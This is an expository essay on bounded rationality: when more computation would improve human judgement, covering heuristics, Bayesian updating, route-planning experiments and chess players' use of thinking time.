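Utility-weighted sampling works less well when a person has to decide how much to pay to avoid a danger. The roulette player who judges the risk to be six times its true size would overpay for protection. Drawing more samples of the same kind hardly helps, because survival would come to mind only about once in 200 million draws. The player would do better to count the chambers and calculate the average loss directly. An agent that has enough computing power to do this should switch procedures, just as the faster laptop buyer should compare all twelve features.

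A person can also choose wrongly when expected benefits and harms are of similar size. Suppose an operation has expected benefits of 1,000 units and expected harms of 414. A single weighted sample is a harm 29% of the time, and the person then refuses an operation with a net expected benefit of 586 units. The average loss is 172 units, the largest possible when expected benefits are 1,000 and expected harms are smaller. The same limit applies when the harms are larger, so a choice based on one sample loses on average at most about 17% of the expected benefits or harms, whichever are larger, as long as the person draws samples in exactly the right proportions.

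People's memories can't always supply those proportions. People can't recall a disaster that nobody has experienced or described, however much is at stake. An agent with an accurate model of a dam could work out how it might fail without relying on memories of other dam failures, and could avoid a loss large enough to justify an enormous amount of computation.

In *Humans*, a talk on doing more with limited resources, Griffiths (2019) argues that training people out of such biases won't work, because their strategy may be a good one for the resources they have. He would rather change the environment they make decisions in. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that one could also add to people's resources, for example by teaching them calculus, Griffiths agreed that new kinds of computation can change which strategy is best.

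### Beliefs that move only part of the way

Something similar to anchoring happens when people revise a belief. In a typical experiment, a researcher secretly picks one of two bags of coloured chips, draws a few chips from it, and asks how likely it is that the chips came from a particular bag. People's answers usually move in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism.

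Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, derive conservatism from a cost of changing one's mind. They assume that a person wants to get close to the Bayesian answer but needs more computation the further the new belief is from the old one. The person chooses the new belief $q$ that minimises

$$D(q \,\|\, \text{Bayesian answer}) + \lambda\, D(q \,\|\, \text{old belief})$$

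where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, and $\lambda$ is the price of computation. The solution is

$$\text{new belief} \propto \text{old belief} \times (\text{likelihood of the evidence})^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

When computation carries no penalty, $\lambda$ is zero and this is Bayes' theorem. When it carries a penalty, the person keeps the old belief at full weight but discounts the evidence. Zhu and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments and found an average weight of 0.47 on the evidence and 0.90 on the old belief. The low weight on the evidence fits the theory. The weight on the old belief is close to the predicted 1 but reliably below it.

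Suppose four chips are drawn from one of two equally likely bags, one with 70% red chips and the other with 30%, and all four are red. The chips then came from the mostly red bag with 97% probability. Someone who gives the evidence a weight of 0.47 estimates 83%, but still bets on the right bag. If the mostly red bag had only a 10% chance at the start, the correct answer is 77%, but the same person estimates 35% and bets on the wrong bag. Reducing the model's penalty on computation to a thousandth of its original value raises the weight on the evidence to 0.999 and corrects the bet. So extra computation improves choices most when strong evidence contradicts a strong earlier belief.

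It is harder to show that computation is what people lack. Children's answers become more Bayesian with age, and Zhu and colleagues roughly reproduce this trend by lowering the penalty on computation from one age group to the next. But they chose these penalties instead of measuring them, and older children may instead have learned better methods. Conservatism could also arise because people misjudge how informative each chip is or avoid giving extreme answers. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, which models guesses about the next item in a sequence, different kinds of penalty on updating also lead to different patterns of error.

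Zhu and Griffiths develop the theory in a 2025 journal article with the same main title, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*. They find that shortages of data and computation interact, because an agent with too little computation may struggle to absorb new data. Such an agent may therefore benefit less from more evidence than from more time to think about the evidence it has.

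## Simple rules that predict as well as complex models

The heuristics discussed so far save time or effort but reduce accuracy. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies simple decision rules, and several colleagues argue that heuristics often don't reduce accuracy at all. When people have only a few past cases to learn from, a rule that ignores most of the information can predict better than a statistical model that uses all of it. If so, an agent with far more computation would gain nothing by switching from the rule to the model, though it might gain by finding a better model.

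### One good reason, or a simple count

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) uses the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It lists nine cues, which are facts about a city that hint at its size. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city among pairs where only one city has the feature. For example, when only one of two cities has a football team in the top league, that city is larger 87% of the time.

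Someone choosing between two cities with the rule "take-the-best" goes through the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and picks the city it favours. With "tallying", they count the cues in favour of each city, giving all cues equal weight, and pick the city with more.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
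| Former exposition site | 91% | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 87% | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 77% | yes | no |
| One-letter number plate | 75% | no | yes |
| University | 71% | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 56% | no | no |
| Formerly in East Germany | 51% | no | no |

The first four cues don't separate Hamburg from Cologne. The fifth favours Hamburg, so take-the-best picks Hamburg as the larger city and ignores the number-plate cue, which favours Cologne. Hamburg was in fact larger, with 1.65 million inhabitants to Cologne's 0.95 million. With tallying, each city gets five points and the person has to guess. Weighting each cue by its validity would also favour Hamburg, but only by 0.77 to 0.75 on the two cues that differ.

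Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the rules on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who had heard of different numbers of cities and knew different amounts about them. With take-the-best, a simulated person who recognised only one of the two cities picked that one. They also tested multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit the data. On average, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best used less than a third of the available facts.

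The regression weights and the cue validities came from the same cities that the questions were about, so this comparison did not yet test prediction. The tie shows that ignoring most of the facts did almost no harm, but not that doing so helps with new cases.

### Contests on new cases

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rules on 20 data sets, covering subjects such as school dropout rates and house prices. Each method learned from one half of the data and predicted the other half. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) report in *Homo Heuristicus* that regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best and tallying predicted the second half more accurately on average. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while regression and tallying used 7.7. Gigerenzer's group asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, and the theorists expected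 take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

Nick Chater and colleagues then compared take-the-best with a neural network and other more powerful methods on the city question. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities, but lost when they had learned from more. But Chater and colleagues tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. Brighton repeated the comparison, testing each method only on cities it had not learned from, and take-the-best beat the others at every sample size.

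*Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) reports closer results in a larger test. It used 63 data sets of 13 to 601 objects each, on subjects from biology to sport. Each method learned from half the objects and then compared pairs from the other half.

| Method | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| One cue only | 73.4% |
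| Tallying | 72.5% |

Logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, beats take-the-best by only 0.4 points. Even always using the same cue, and guessing when it doesn't separate the options, loses only 1.3 points. Tallying comes last in the table but was generally the most accurate method with very few training examples.

In the published reviews of *Learning From Small Samples*, which was accepted by the machine-learning conference NIPS, a reviewer objected that the models compared with the simple rules were weak. Şimşek and Buckmann replied with results for a stronger method, a support vector machine tuned to each data set. Tallying still did better on average with seven or fewer training examples, and take-the-best was as good or slightly worse at most sample sizes.

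### Why a flexible model can predict worse

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with the trade-off between bias and variance that also explained why people might exaggerate rare disasters. For a model that learns from past cases,

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Variance is again how much the result changes from one sample to the next, but the samples are now past cases instead of imagined outcomes. Noise is the part no method can predict, like the traffic that keeps even an ideal driver from always picking the faster route.

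Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days and used each curve to predict the other days. Curves with more bends fitted the 30 days better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted the other days best. More flexible curves also followed chance warm and cold spells in the sample, which don't help to predict other days.

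Regression has a similar problem with few cases, because it estimates a separate weight for each cue and accounts for overlap between cues. Take-the-best ignores that overlap. When Gigerenzer and Brighton changed the rule to take account of the cues already checked when ordering the rest, its accuracy on the city question fell to about that of the more complex methods.

But ignoring overlap can also make predictions worse. Take-the-best did worse than the modified version in an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated and no combination of weaker cues could outweigh a stronger one. Take-the-best was unbiased there but had higher variance. Gigerenzer's school therefore studies which rules work well in which environments, which it calls "ecological rationality". Earlier research found that tallying does well when the cues are correlated, when they explain at most half of the variation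 in the outcome, and when there are no more than ten objects per cue.

### Is it ever best to ignore information?

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that in such environments minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if thinking took no time or effort. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love argue that ignoring information is never the best solution. They accept that simple rules often beat ordinary regression on small samples, but attribute this to ordinary regression relying too heavily on the data.

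A Bayesian model combines the data with a prior, meaning what one expects before seeing the data. One way to add a prior to regression is to choose the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \theta \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $X$ contains the cues, $y$ contains the outcomes, and $\theta$ is the strength of a prior that favours small weights. If $\theta$ is zero, this is ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of each cue is known in advance. They prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink towards zero but become equal relative to one another. Only relative weights matter when choosing between two options, so the model reduces to tallying.

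Parpart and colleagues derive take-the-best from a second model, whose prior suppresses information about how cues overlap. When the prior is infinitely strong, the model treats each cue separately, according to its validity. It becomes take-the-best only because they also make it decide by whichever cue gives the strongest signal. The prior explains why one might ignore overlap, but not why one should stop at a single cue.

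Parpart and colleagues tested the second model on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. With 10 or 20 training comparisons, tallying beat ordinary regression on 11 of the 20, and take-the-best beat it on 18. But models with a prior of intermediate strength generally did better than both the heuristics and ordinary regression. When the cue directions were known in advance, an intermediate prior did best on all 20 data sets.

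Parpart and colleagues present these gains as curves for each data set, without an average. An invented example shows how large the gain from such a compromise could be. Suppose the true weights of the cues are typically 20 units above or below an average of 100, and a weight estimated from one observation is typically off by 100 units. Equal weights are typically off by 20 units however much data there is, while weights estimated from $n$ observations are typically off by $100/\sqrt{n}$ units. The best compromise moves each weight a fraction $n/(n+25)$ of the way from 100 to its estimate.

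| Observations | Error with equal weights | Error with estimated weights | Error with the best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 31.6 | 16.9 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The compromise always has the smallest error, and its advantage is greatest at 25 observations, where its error is 29% smaller than that of either alternative. With ten observations, its error is only about 3 units lower than that of equal weights. Another 90 observations would lower it by a further 8 units. The effect on choices may be smaller still, because slightly better weights often lead to the same choice.

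The compromise also requires knowing how much the true weights vary. Parpart and colleagues tried about 20 strengths of prior on each data set and compared their accuracy on the test cases. Someone making a real prediction has to choose the strength beforehand, which may be feasible because the best strength was roughly the same whether the model was trained on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. No heuristic can beat the unbounded optimum, so take-the-best can beat regression only when regression falls short of that optimum. Gigerenzer and Brighton are right that more calculation of the wrong kind makes predictions worse, but a better kind could still improve them. They also point out that anyone who learns from few cases has to assume that some patterns are more likely than others. Parpart and colleagues agree that heuristics work because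 they contain a good assumption about this. An agent with more computation would need a better assumption to predict better, and it can't always work one out from the few cases it has.

### What more computation adds to the same data

Şimşek and Buckmann calculate how quickly a person can learn which way a cue points. After a single informative case, the person's expected accuracy is already at least 83% of the most that the cue allows. Further cases raise accuracy exactly as further imagined days of traffic did for the driver. But the driver can imagine more days by thinking for longer, whereas the learner has to observe more cases. Extra computation can only help the learner make better use of the cases already observed.

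More computation could be used to search for the best version of take-the-best. With nine cues, each of which could point either way, there are about 186 million versions. Finding the best one is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of cues grows. For the German cities, the best order gets 75.8% of known pairs right, ordering by validity gets 74.2%, and a random order gets 70%. The full search adds only 1.6 points over ordering by validity, and Şimşek and Buckmann think the order it finds is unlikely to do as well on new cases. In their comparison, a partial search for a better order was no more accurate on new pairs than take-the-best.

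An agent could also average the predictions of several models so some of their errors cancel. If the models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging two of them reduces the squared error by a quarter, and averaging more can at most halve it. Models that learn from the same few cases tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the gain.

A third option is to learn from other problems. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that train on huge numbers of data tables, many of them artificial, before they make predictions about a new one. This training uses a lot of computation to learn what patterns to expect, which amounts to learning a better prior.

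Earlier attempts to improve predictions from small data sets with complex methods had mixed results. *PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024) compared methods on 44 data sets with at most 500 cases each. Deep neural networks and programs that automatically select and tune a model often did not do appreciably better than logistic regression.

Recent pretrained models have a clearer advantage in lending. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods for predicting which borrowers will default, using 14 data sets. With 750 past cases, pretrained models ranked a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't 70.0% of the time, compared with 67.3% for logistic regression. The gain was much larger for predicting what share of a loan the lender would lose after a default. With only 130 cases, pretrained models explained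 45% of the variation in losses and linear regression explained 17%. The gap narrowed with more data, as one would expect if the advantage comes from a better prior.

On other problems, complex models predict little better than simple ones. *A JEPA Recipe for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes scores for two pretrained models and a simple linear model on 23 classification data sets, not all of them small. The linear model beat both pretrained models on six data sets and came within one percentage point of the better one on ten more. But on four it was 9 to 18 points behind the better one. For example, it scored 61% at predicting health risks in pregnancy, compared with 78% for the better pretrained model. In such cases, probably no weighted sum of the cues can capture the pattern.

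These comparisons use regression or another linear model as the simple model, not take-the-best or tallying. In Şimşek and Buckmann's study, logistic regression was only slightly more accurate than take-the-best, so complex models' gain over take-the-best may often be similar to their gain over regression.

Pretrained models don't necessarily need much computation to make a prediction. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the full TabPFNv2 model with a version that has half as many layers, or successive stages of calculation. Halving the layers lowered the score only from 0.844 to 0.841 on a small diabetes data set, and raised it from 0.900 to 0.903 on a heart disease data set. On the MIMIC hospital records, both versions scored about 0.77, while XGBoost, which builds many decision trees and uses no pretraining, scored 0.82.

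## Planning a short route when looking ahead has a price

Each problem so far has called for a single choice or estimate. Planning involves several choices in a row, and the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. A traveller who chooses among three next towns at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible routes. Nobody can consider them all, so the traveller also has to decide which towns to think about and when to stop planning and leave.

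In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) worked out the best way to make these decisions in a route-planning game and compared it with what people did. The game is small enough that one can also calculate how much better people would do if looking ahead were free.

### Choosing what to think about next

Callaway and colleagues treat planning as a series of decisions in its own right. The state is what the planner has worked out so far. At each point the planner can examine one more future position, or stop and follow the plan that now looks best. Each examination has a fixed cost, $\lambda$. Stopping earns the expected value of the chosen plan, with every unexamined position counted at its average. If $b$ is what the planner knows now and $b'$ is what it will know after examining position $i$, then

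$$Q(b, \text{examine } i) = -\lambda + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a} Q(b', a)\big], \qquad Q(b, \text{stop}) = \max_{p} V(b, p)$$

Here $V(b,p)$ is the expected value of plan $p$, and $Q$ is the total the planner can expect if it takes an action and then makes the best decisions. The best policy always takes the action with the highest $Q$. Its average result is the bounded optimum for a planner that loses $\lambda$ with each examination.

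*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) applies the same description to search programs in general, not just route planning. It treats their familiar rules for choosing what to examine next as different approximations to the value of a step for the final decision.

### Sixteen hidden rewards

In the game, a cartoon spider makes three moves through a web, starting from the centre along any of four arms. Each arm has one position for the first move, one for the second, and a choice of two for the third, which makes 16 positions and eight routes. Every position hides a reward of −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, all equally likely, and the score is the sum of the three rewards on the route.

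Before moving, participants could click on positions to reveal their rewards. They could only click next to the centre or next to a position they had already revealed, and after each click they had to wait three seconds. The clicks stand for thoughts about the future, which researchers can't observe directly, and the delay stands for the cost of computation. Revealed rewards stay on the screen, so the game doesn't test memory. (Strictly speaking, a click brings new information, and a planner who thought infinitely fast but couldn't click would gain nothing. The comparison with free computation only works if one treats the hidden rewards as things a planner could work out by thinking.)

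The first click is worth 3.75 points on average. Every route has an expected value of 0 before any click. If the click reveals a positive reward, which happens half the time, the planner takes that arm and gains 7.5 points on average. Otherwise, the planner takes another arm, which is still worth 0 on average. No later click can add more than 3.75 points on average, because revealing a reward can't raise the value of the best route by more than that reward. So if a click costs more than 3.75 points, the best policy is to choose a route without clicking.

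Suppose the first click reveals +10. One more click can't improve the decision, because whatever it reveals, this arm will still be at least as good as any other. But two more clicks along the same arm reveal one side of the fork, and knowing that is worth another 3.75 points. A short-sighted planner, who values each click by itself, stops here, whereas the best policy continues if each click deducts less than about 1.9 points. Callaway and colleagues found that the short-sighted policy generally scored poorly and predicted people's clicks poorly.

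### How people searched

Callaway and colleagues compared the best policy with 48 heuristic models, which combined three search orders with every mix of four shortcuts. Breadth-first search examines the nearest positions first, depth-first search follows one route to its end before starting another, and best-first search extends whichever route looks best so far. The shortcuts were to stop searching once a route is good enough, to stop when one route is well ahead of the next best, to abandon a route after a bad loss, and to look only a fixed number of steps ahead.

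In the first experiment, 95 people played 25 rounds each. They clicked on a route that currently looked best 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The optimal policy does so between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on the cost of a click. This policy predicted people's clicks better overall than any heuristic model, but its lead was narrow when the models were compared person by person. It was the best model for 45 participants, and a version of best-first search was the best for 41. Best-first search is nearly optimal in this web, so the two are hard to tell apart.

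The second experiment, with 298 participants and four straight routes of five steps each, separated them. The best policy resembled breadth-first search when the large rewards could only be on the first step, and depth-first search when they could only be on the last. When they could be on any step, it resembled best-first search. Participants' clicks changed in the same way. For example, when large rewards could only be on the last step, participants ignored small losses on the way and clicked through to the end.

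In the third experiment, 291 people played on the original web but could click on any position at any time. When rewards grew with distance, the best policy was to start at the end and work backwards, and participants most often clicked on an end position first. When rewards were alike everywhere, participants searched forwards more than necessary. In 92.4% of their clicks, they had already revealed the preceding position on the route, compared with 75.5% for the best policy. This bias hardly affected the score, since a planner who only searches forwards does almost as well as the best policy.

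The fourth experiment replaced the web with a road trip. The 93 participants looked for the cheapest series of hotels across an island with 11 cities, and had to type a city's name to see its price. They looked up a city out of order only 7.2% of the time, and did so more often when it was more useful.

Across the four experiments, the best policy predicted people's clicks better than every heuristic model in seven of eight environments. In the road trip, it did so only after Callaway and colleagues added a preference for searching forwards. They suggest that the preference reflects a real difference in mental effort. In everyday life, people often have to imagine a first step before they know where they could go next, and working backwards from a result to its possible causes is harder than imagining forwards. If so, the model left out one of the brain's limits, and people are closer to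 their bounded optimum than it implies.

### When looking is free

If clicks cost nothing, the planner reveals every reward and takes the best of the eight routes. At each fork it picks the better of two rewards, which averages 4.4 points, so a single arm also averages 4.4 points. The best of four arms averages 17.6.

Participants in the first experiment earned one cent for every two points, counting a starting balance of 100 points. Their average bonus of $2.43 therefore implies a score of about 15.4 points per round. Callaway and colleagues report how this compares with random clicking and with the best possible use of the same number of clicks, so all the levels can go on one scale:

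| Planner | Points per round |
|---|---|
| No clicks | 0 |
| Random clicks, as many as participants made | 10.5 |
| Participants | 15.4 |
| Best policy with the same number of clicks | 16.4 |
| Everything revealed | 17.6 |

The average participant scored just over two points, or 12%, below the unbounded optimum. A little under half of this gap comes from clicking on the wrong positions, and the rest from not clicking on all of them. Someone who revealed everything in every round would have spent 20 minutes just waiting and earned about 27 cents more than the average participant.

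These scores don't subtract anything for the time people spent. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues had earlier tested a version that deducted one point for each click instead of imposing a delay. The web had three arms and 12 positions. After these deductions, the 51 participants kept 6.5 points per round, 70% of the best policy's 9.3. They stopped clicking too early far more often than too late, but their most common mistake was to click on a different position from the one the best policy would have chosen.

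With free clicks, the same web is worth 15.3 points, 8.8 more than participants kept. Participants fell 2.8 points short of the bounded optimum, which is 6.0 points below the unbounded one. Most of those 6.0 points are fees. A click gains at most 3.75 points on average before its fee, so the best bounded policy needs at least 3.4 clicks per round to keep 9.3 points after fees. Free clicks save those fees, which are at least 3.4 points, so at most 2.6 points come from finding a better route. A participant who paid to reveal all 12 positions would have kept only 3.3 points, about half of what people actually kept.

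A second experiment in the same study used rewards of up to 48 points on either the last or the first step, so a click cost little compared with what it could reveal. The table also includes the value of free clicks, calculated for a web of the same shape.

| Largest rewards | Participants' score after fees | Share of the best policy's score | Value with free clicks | Participants' share of that |
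|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same on every step | 6.5 | 70% | 15.3 | 43% |
| On the last step | 31.3 | about 80% | 45.3 | 69% |
| On the first step | 25.1 | about 80% | 34.7 | 72% |

Participants' share of the bounded optimum varies by only about 10 percentage points across the three versions, but their share of the unbounded optimum varies by almost 30. The second share depends on how much a click costs relative to the rewards at stake.

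People respond to this ratio. He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, charged either one or five points per click in a similar web. When rewards ranged from a loss of 1,000 points to a gain of 100, participants made about 5.6 clicks per round at either price. When no reward was larger than six points, they made 2.6 clicks at the low price and 0.6 at the high one. Even 0.6 was too many, because each click cost five points and gained at most two on average. But that number fell over the 35 rounds, so participants were still learning.

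### How the best policy changes as looking gets cheaper

When looking ahead costs a lot, the best policy is best-first search, which keeps to the route that already looks best, because this is the quickest way to a decision. When looking ahead costs little, stopping early makes sense only if a route is exceptional, and an unexplored arm is more likely to contain such a route than one that has turned out moderately good. In the first experiment of Callaway and colleagues' 2022 study, participants who clicked more followed best-first search less, as this account predicts (correlation −0.48).

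In large problems, the number of looks available can change the direction of search even more. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, studied planners that must decide in advance how to spread a limited number of looks over a huge tree of choices. If good positions are rare, a planner with few looks should use them all on the first-step options. With many looks, it should consider just two options at each position and look as many steps ahead as it can.

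If clicks are free, their order doesn't matter, and the planner has no reason to stop while any unseen reward could change its choice. It only has to add up the rewards on each of eight routes and take the route with the largest total. Finding the best policy when clicks are costly is much harder, because the problem has more than four billion possible patterns of revealed rewards. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes such problems as exponentially more complex than the route problem itself. An agent can skip this harder problem if clicks cost it little enough.

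These studies do not deduct points for the computation that the best policy uses to choose its next click. Even the best procedure a brain could run might therefore lose some of the 2.8 points that participants lost in the version with fees.

Looking ahead for free helps planners only if they use what they see. In 98.6% of rounds in the version with fees, people chose the best route given what they had revealed. Language models may do this less reliably. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that models playing a game write out deep searches but choose their moves by a shallow evaluation. One possible reason it suggests is that nothing penalises the models for deliberation that doesn't affect the decision.

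### Why longer routes leave more to gain

A route in the original web is worth at most 30 points, and only about one round in ten contains a route worth that much. Someone who already averages 15.4 points therefore can't gain much from seeing everything, however low the fee for looking.

The best possible score rises with the length of the route. Suppose each step offers two new positions, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. With three steps, there are 14 possible positions, and the best route is worth 1.95 points on average. With 100 steps, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> positions, and the best route is worth roughly 96 points. A planner who looks one step ahead and takes the better position gains an average of half a point per step, or 50 points over 100 steps. A planner who looks two steps ahead before every move gains about 66. The one-step planner therefore falls about 46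 points short of the best route. This gap grows with the length of the route, whereas in the web it could never exceed a fixed amount.

People can look further ahead than two steps. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015), participants traced a path up a 12-row triangular grid of disks that scrolled down a touchscreen. Larger disks earned more points, and each touch left a choice of two disks in the next row. Participants' paths suggested that they looked about 3.5 rows ahead when the grid moved fast and 5 rows ahead when it moved slowly. Yet their scores were only about 4% higher at the slow speed.

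Snider and colleagues concluded that people added up every possible path as far ahead as they could see, doing about four times as many additions per move at the slow speed. Planning this way takes a lot of computation, because each extra row doubles the number of paths. The whole grid has 2,048 paths, but many of them share disks, so a machine given the whole grid doesn't need to add up each path separately. It can start at the top and work down, noting for each disk which of the two above it leads to the better total. This always finds the best path and takes 66 comparisons, so a better procedure avoids most of the work, as it does for the product 1 × 2 × … × 8.

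When routes don't share positions, this method saves nothing, and the planner has to leave most of the tree unexamined. Pemantle (2009) proved in *Search cost for a nearly optimal path in a binary tree* how many positions the planner must examine to find a route almost as good as the best one. If half of all positions are good, the number grows in proportion to $n/\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted shortfall. For a route of 100 steps and a shortfall of 5%, this is on the order of 2,000 positions out of more than 10<sup>30</sup>. So few are enough because the search abandons a route soon after the route turns bad.

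If fewer than half of the positions are good, the number grows at least as fast as $n\,e^{c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ for some constant $c$. Suppose a shortfall of 10% takes 100 looks per step. At this rate, a shortfall of 5% takes about 670, 2.5% takes 10,000, and 1% takes about two million. An agent with 100 times the computation could then cut its shortfall from 10% to 2.5%, but would need a further 200-fold increase to reach 1%.

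## How long chess players think, and what deeper search adds

In the web game, a planner who could look ahead for free would find the best route. Every chess position also has a best move, but in most positions even the strongest programs can't be certain what it is. Chess players lose if their clock runs out, so records of their games show how people divide limited thinking time in a game they know well. Chess programs can play at any speed, so they show how much extra computation would improve play.

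### Where players spend their time

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied about 12.5 million games played in 2019 on the website Lichess under 11 time limits. They excluded the openings, which players often know by heart, and the late stages of very long games, leaving 519 million moves.

To measure how much thinking was worth in each position, they used the chess program Stockfish as both a hasty player and a careful one. The hasty version looks one ply ahead (a ply is a single move by one player) and picks the move that leads to the best-looking position. The careful version looks 15 plies ahead, and at that depth Stockfish plays better than a grandmaster. Russek and colleagues converted its evaluations into probabilities of winning. If $m_1$ is the hasty choice, $m_{15}$ the careful one, and $U_{15}$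 the probability of winning according to the careful version, then

$$\text{benefit of thinking} = U_{15}(m_{15}) - U_{15}(m_1)$$

In one position, the hasty version captures a pawn with its queen. The careful version sees that this would expose the king to a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate, so the extra thinking avoids that loss. When both versions choose the same move, the extra thinking has no benefit. This benefit is the planning model's value of computation, before subtracting a penalty for the time spent.

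At all 11 time limits, players thought longer when thinking was worth more. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking was worth 40 percentage points than when it was worth nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was modestly stronger among better players.

Players can't know in advance whether thinking will change their move, so Russek and colleagues also calculated the expected benefit of thinking, which is high when several moves look about equally good and more thought could change their ranking. This predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Even when the obvious move was the best, players took longer if the alternatives looked close. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports a similar pattern among strong players in fast games. They thought longest when the best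 move was better than the second-best by about a tenth of a pawn, a gap small enough to make the choice hard but large enough for it to matter.

Thinking costs time that a player may need later. Russek and colleagues measured this cost from how often players won with a given position and a given number of seconds left. Losing a few seconds hardly matters to a player with plenty of time, but the cost rises steeply as the clock approaches zero. A simple formula with this shape is $a\,(t/T)^b$, where $t$ is the time spent on the move, $T$ is the time left, and $b$ is greater than 1. The longest time worth spending is then

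$$t_{\max} = T\left(\frac{\text{benefit}}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

If $b$ is 2, for example, a benefit four times as large justifies thinking twice as long, and a player with ten times as much time left should think ten times as long. Players' average thinking times were broadly consistent with this. They rose more slowly than the benefit and, in the comparison above, in proportion to the length of the game.

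Within a single game, players adjusted less closely to the time left on the clock. The best policy in this model is to speed up as time runs out, but players were slowest in the middle of the game, perhaps because they already knew their openings. To predict thinking times in seconds, Russek and colleagues also had to multiply Stockfish's computing times by 20,000, a factor they chose freely. The study is therefore strong evidence that people think longer where thinking is worth more, but it doesn't show that they think for the right length of time.

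### How much extra time helps people

*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared professional players with an engine of about the same strength, using 106,391 moves from tournament games between players of at least grandmaster standard. In each position, a version of Stockfish that searched 12 plies ahead chose a move, and a much stronger version that searched 21 plies ahead evaluated both that move and the professional's. The two moves were equally good in 60% of positions.

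Each extra hour left on the clock made a professional 3.9 percentage points more likely to find a better move than the weaker engine's, and 2.5 points less likely to play a worse one. Each extra minute spent on a particular move, however, was associated with a 1.5-point higher chance of a worse move than the engine's and only a 0.7-point higher chance of a better one. Players think longer in difficult positions, where they are also more likely to go wrong, so this doesn't mean that thinking harms them. The paper's abstract associates faster moves with more frequent departures from the engine's standard, but its estimates show the opposite.

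Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with so few pieces that computers have worked out perfect play. They also found that players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, although players with more time left blundered less. Extra time reduced blunders proportionally more for stronger players. But a small increase in the difficulty of the position affected the blunder rate more than a large increase in the time available.

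The loss is clearest when time has nearly run out. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares people with a neural network that imitates human moves but can't see the clock. When players were critically short of time, their moves lost about 0.15 pawns more on average than the network's.

People can also learn to look further ahead. Chess is too complicated for this to be measured precisely, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a model of tree search to people's moves and found that players looked further ahead as they became more skilled and when they had more time per move. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* estimates that experienced players of this game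 search roughly five plies ahead.

In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) relate this finding to a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from looking ahead or from recognising patterns. These skills may be connected, since a player who recognises a familiar group of pieces has less to work out and can follow a line further.

### Why depth grows so slowly

Suppose there are 30 legal moves in every position. Looking one ply ahead then means examining 30 positions, looking two plies ahead means examining 900, and looking $d$ plies ahead means examining $30^d$. A player who can examine $N$ positions therefore reaches a depth of

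$$d = \frac{\log N}{\log 30}$$

Each extra ply requires 30 times as much computation. A millionfold increase in computation adds about 4.1 plies, or two moves by each side, regardless of how deep the player could already search.

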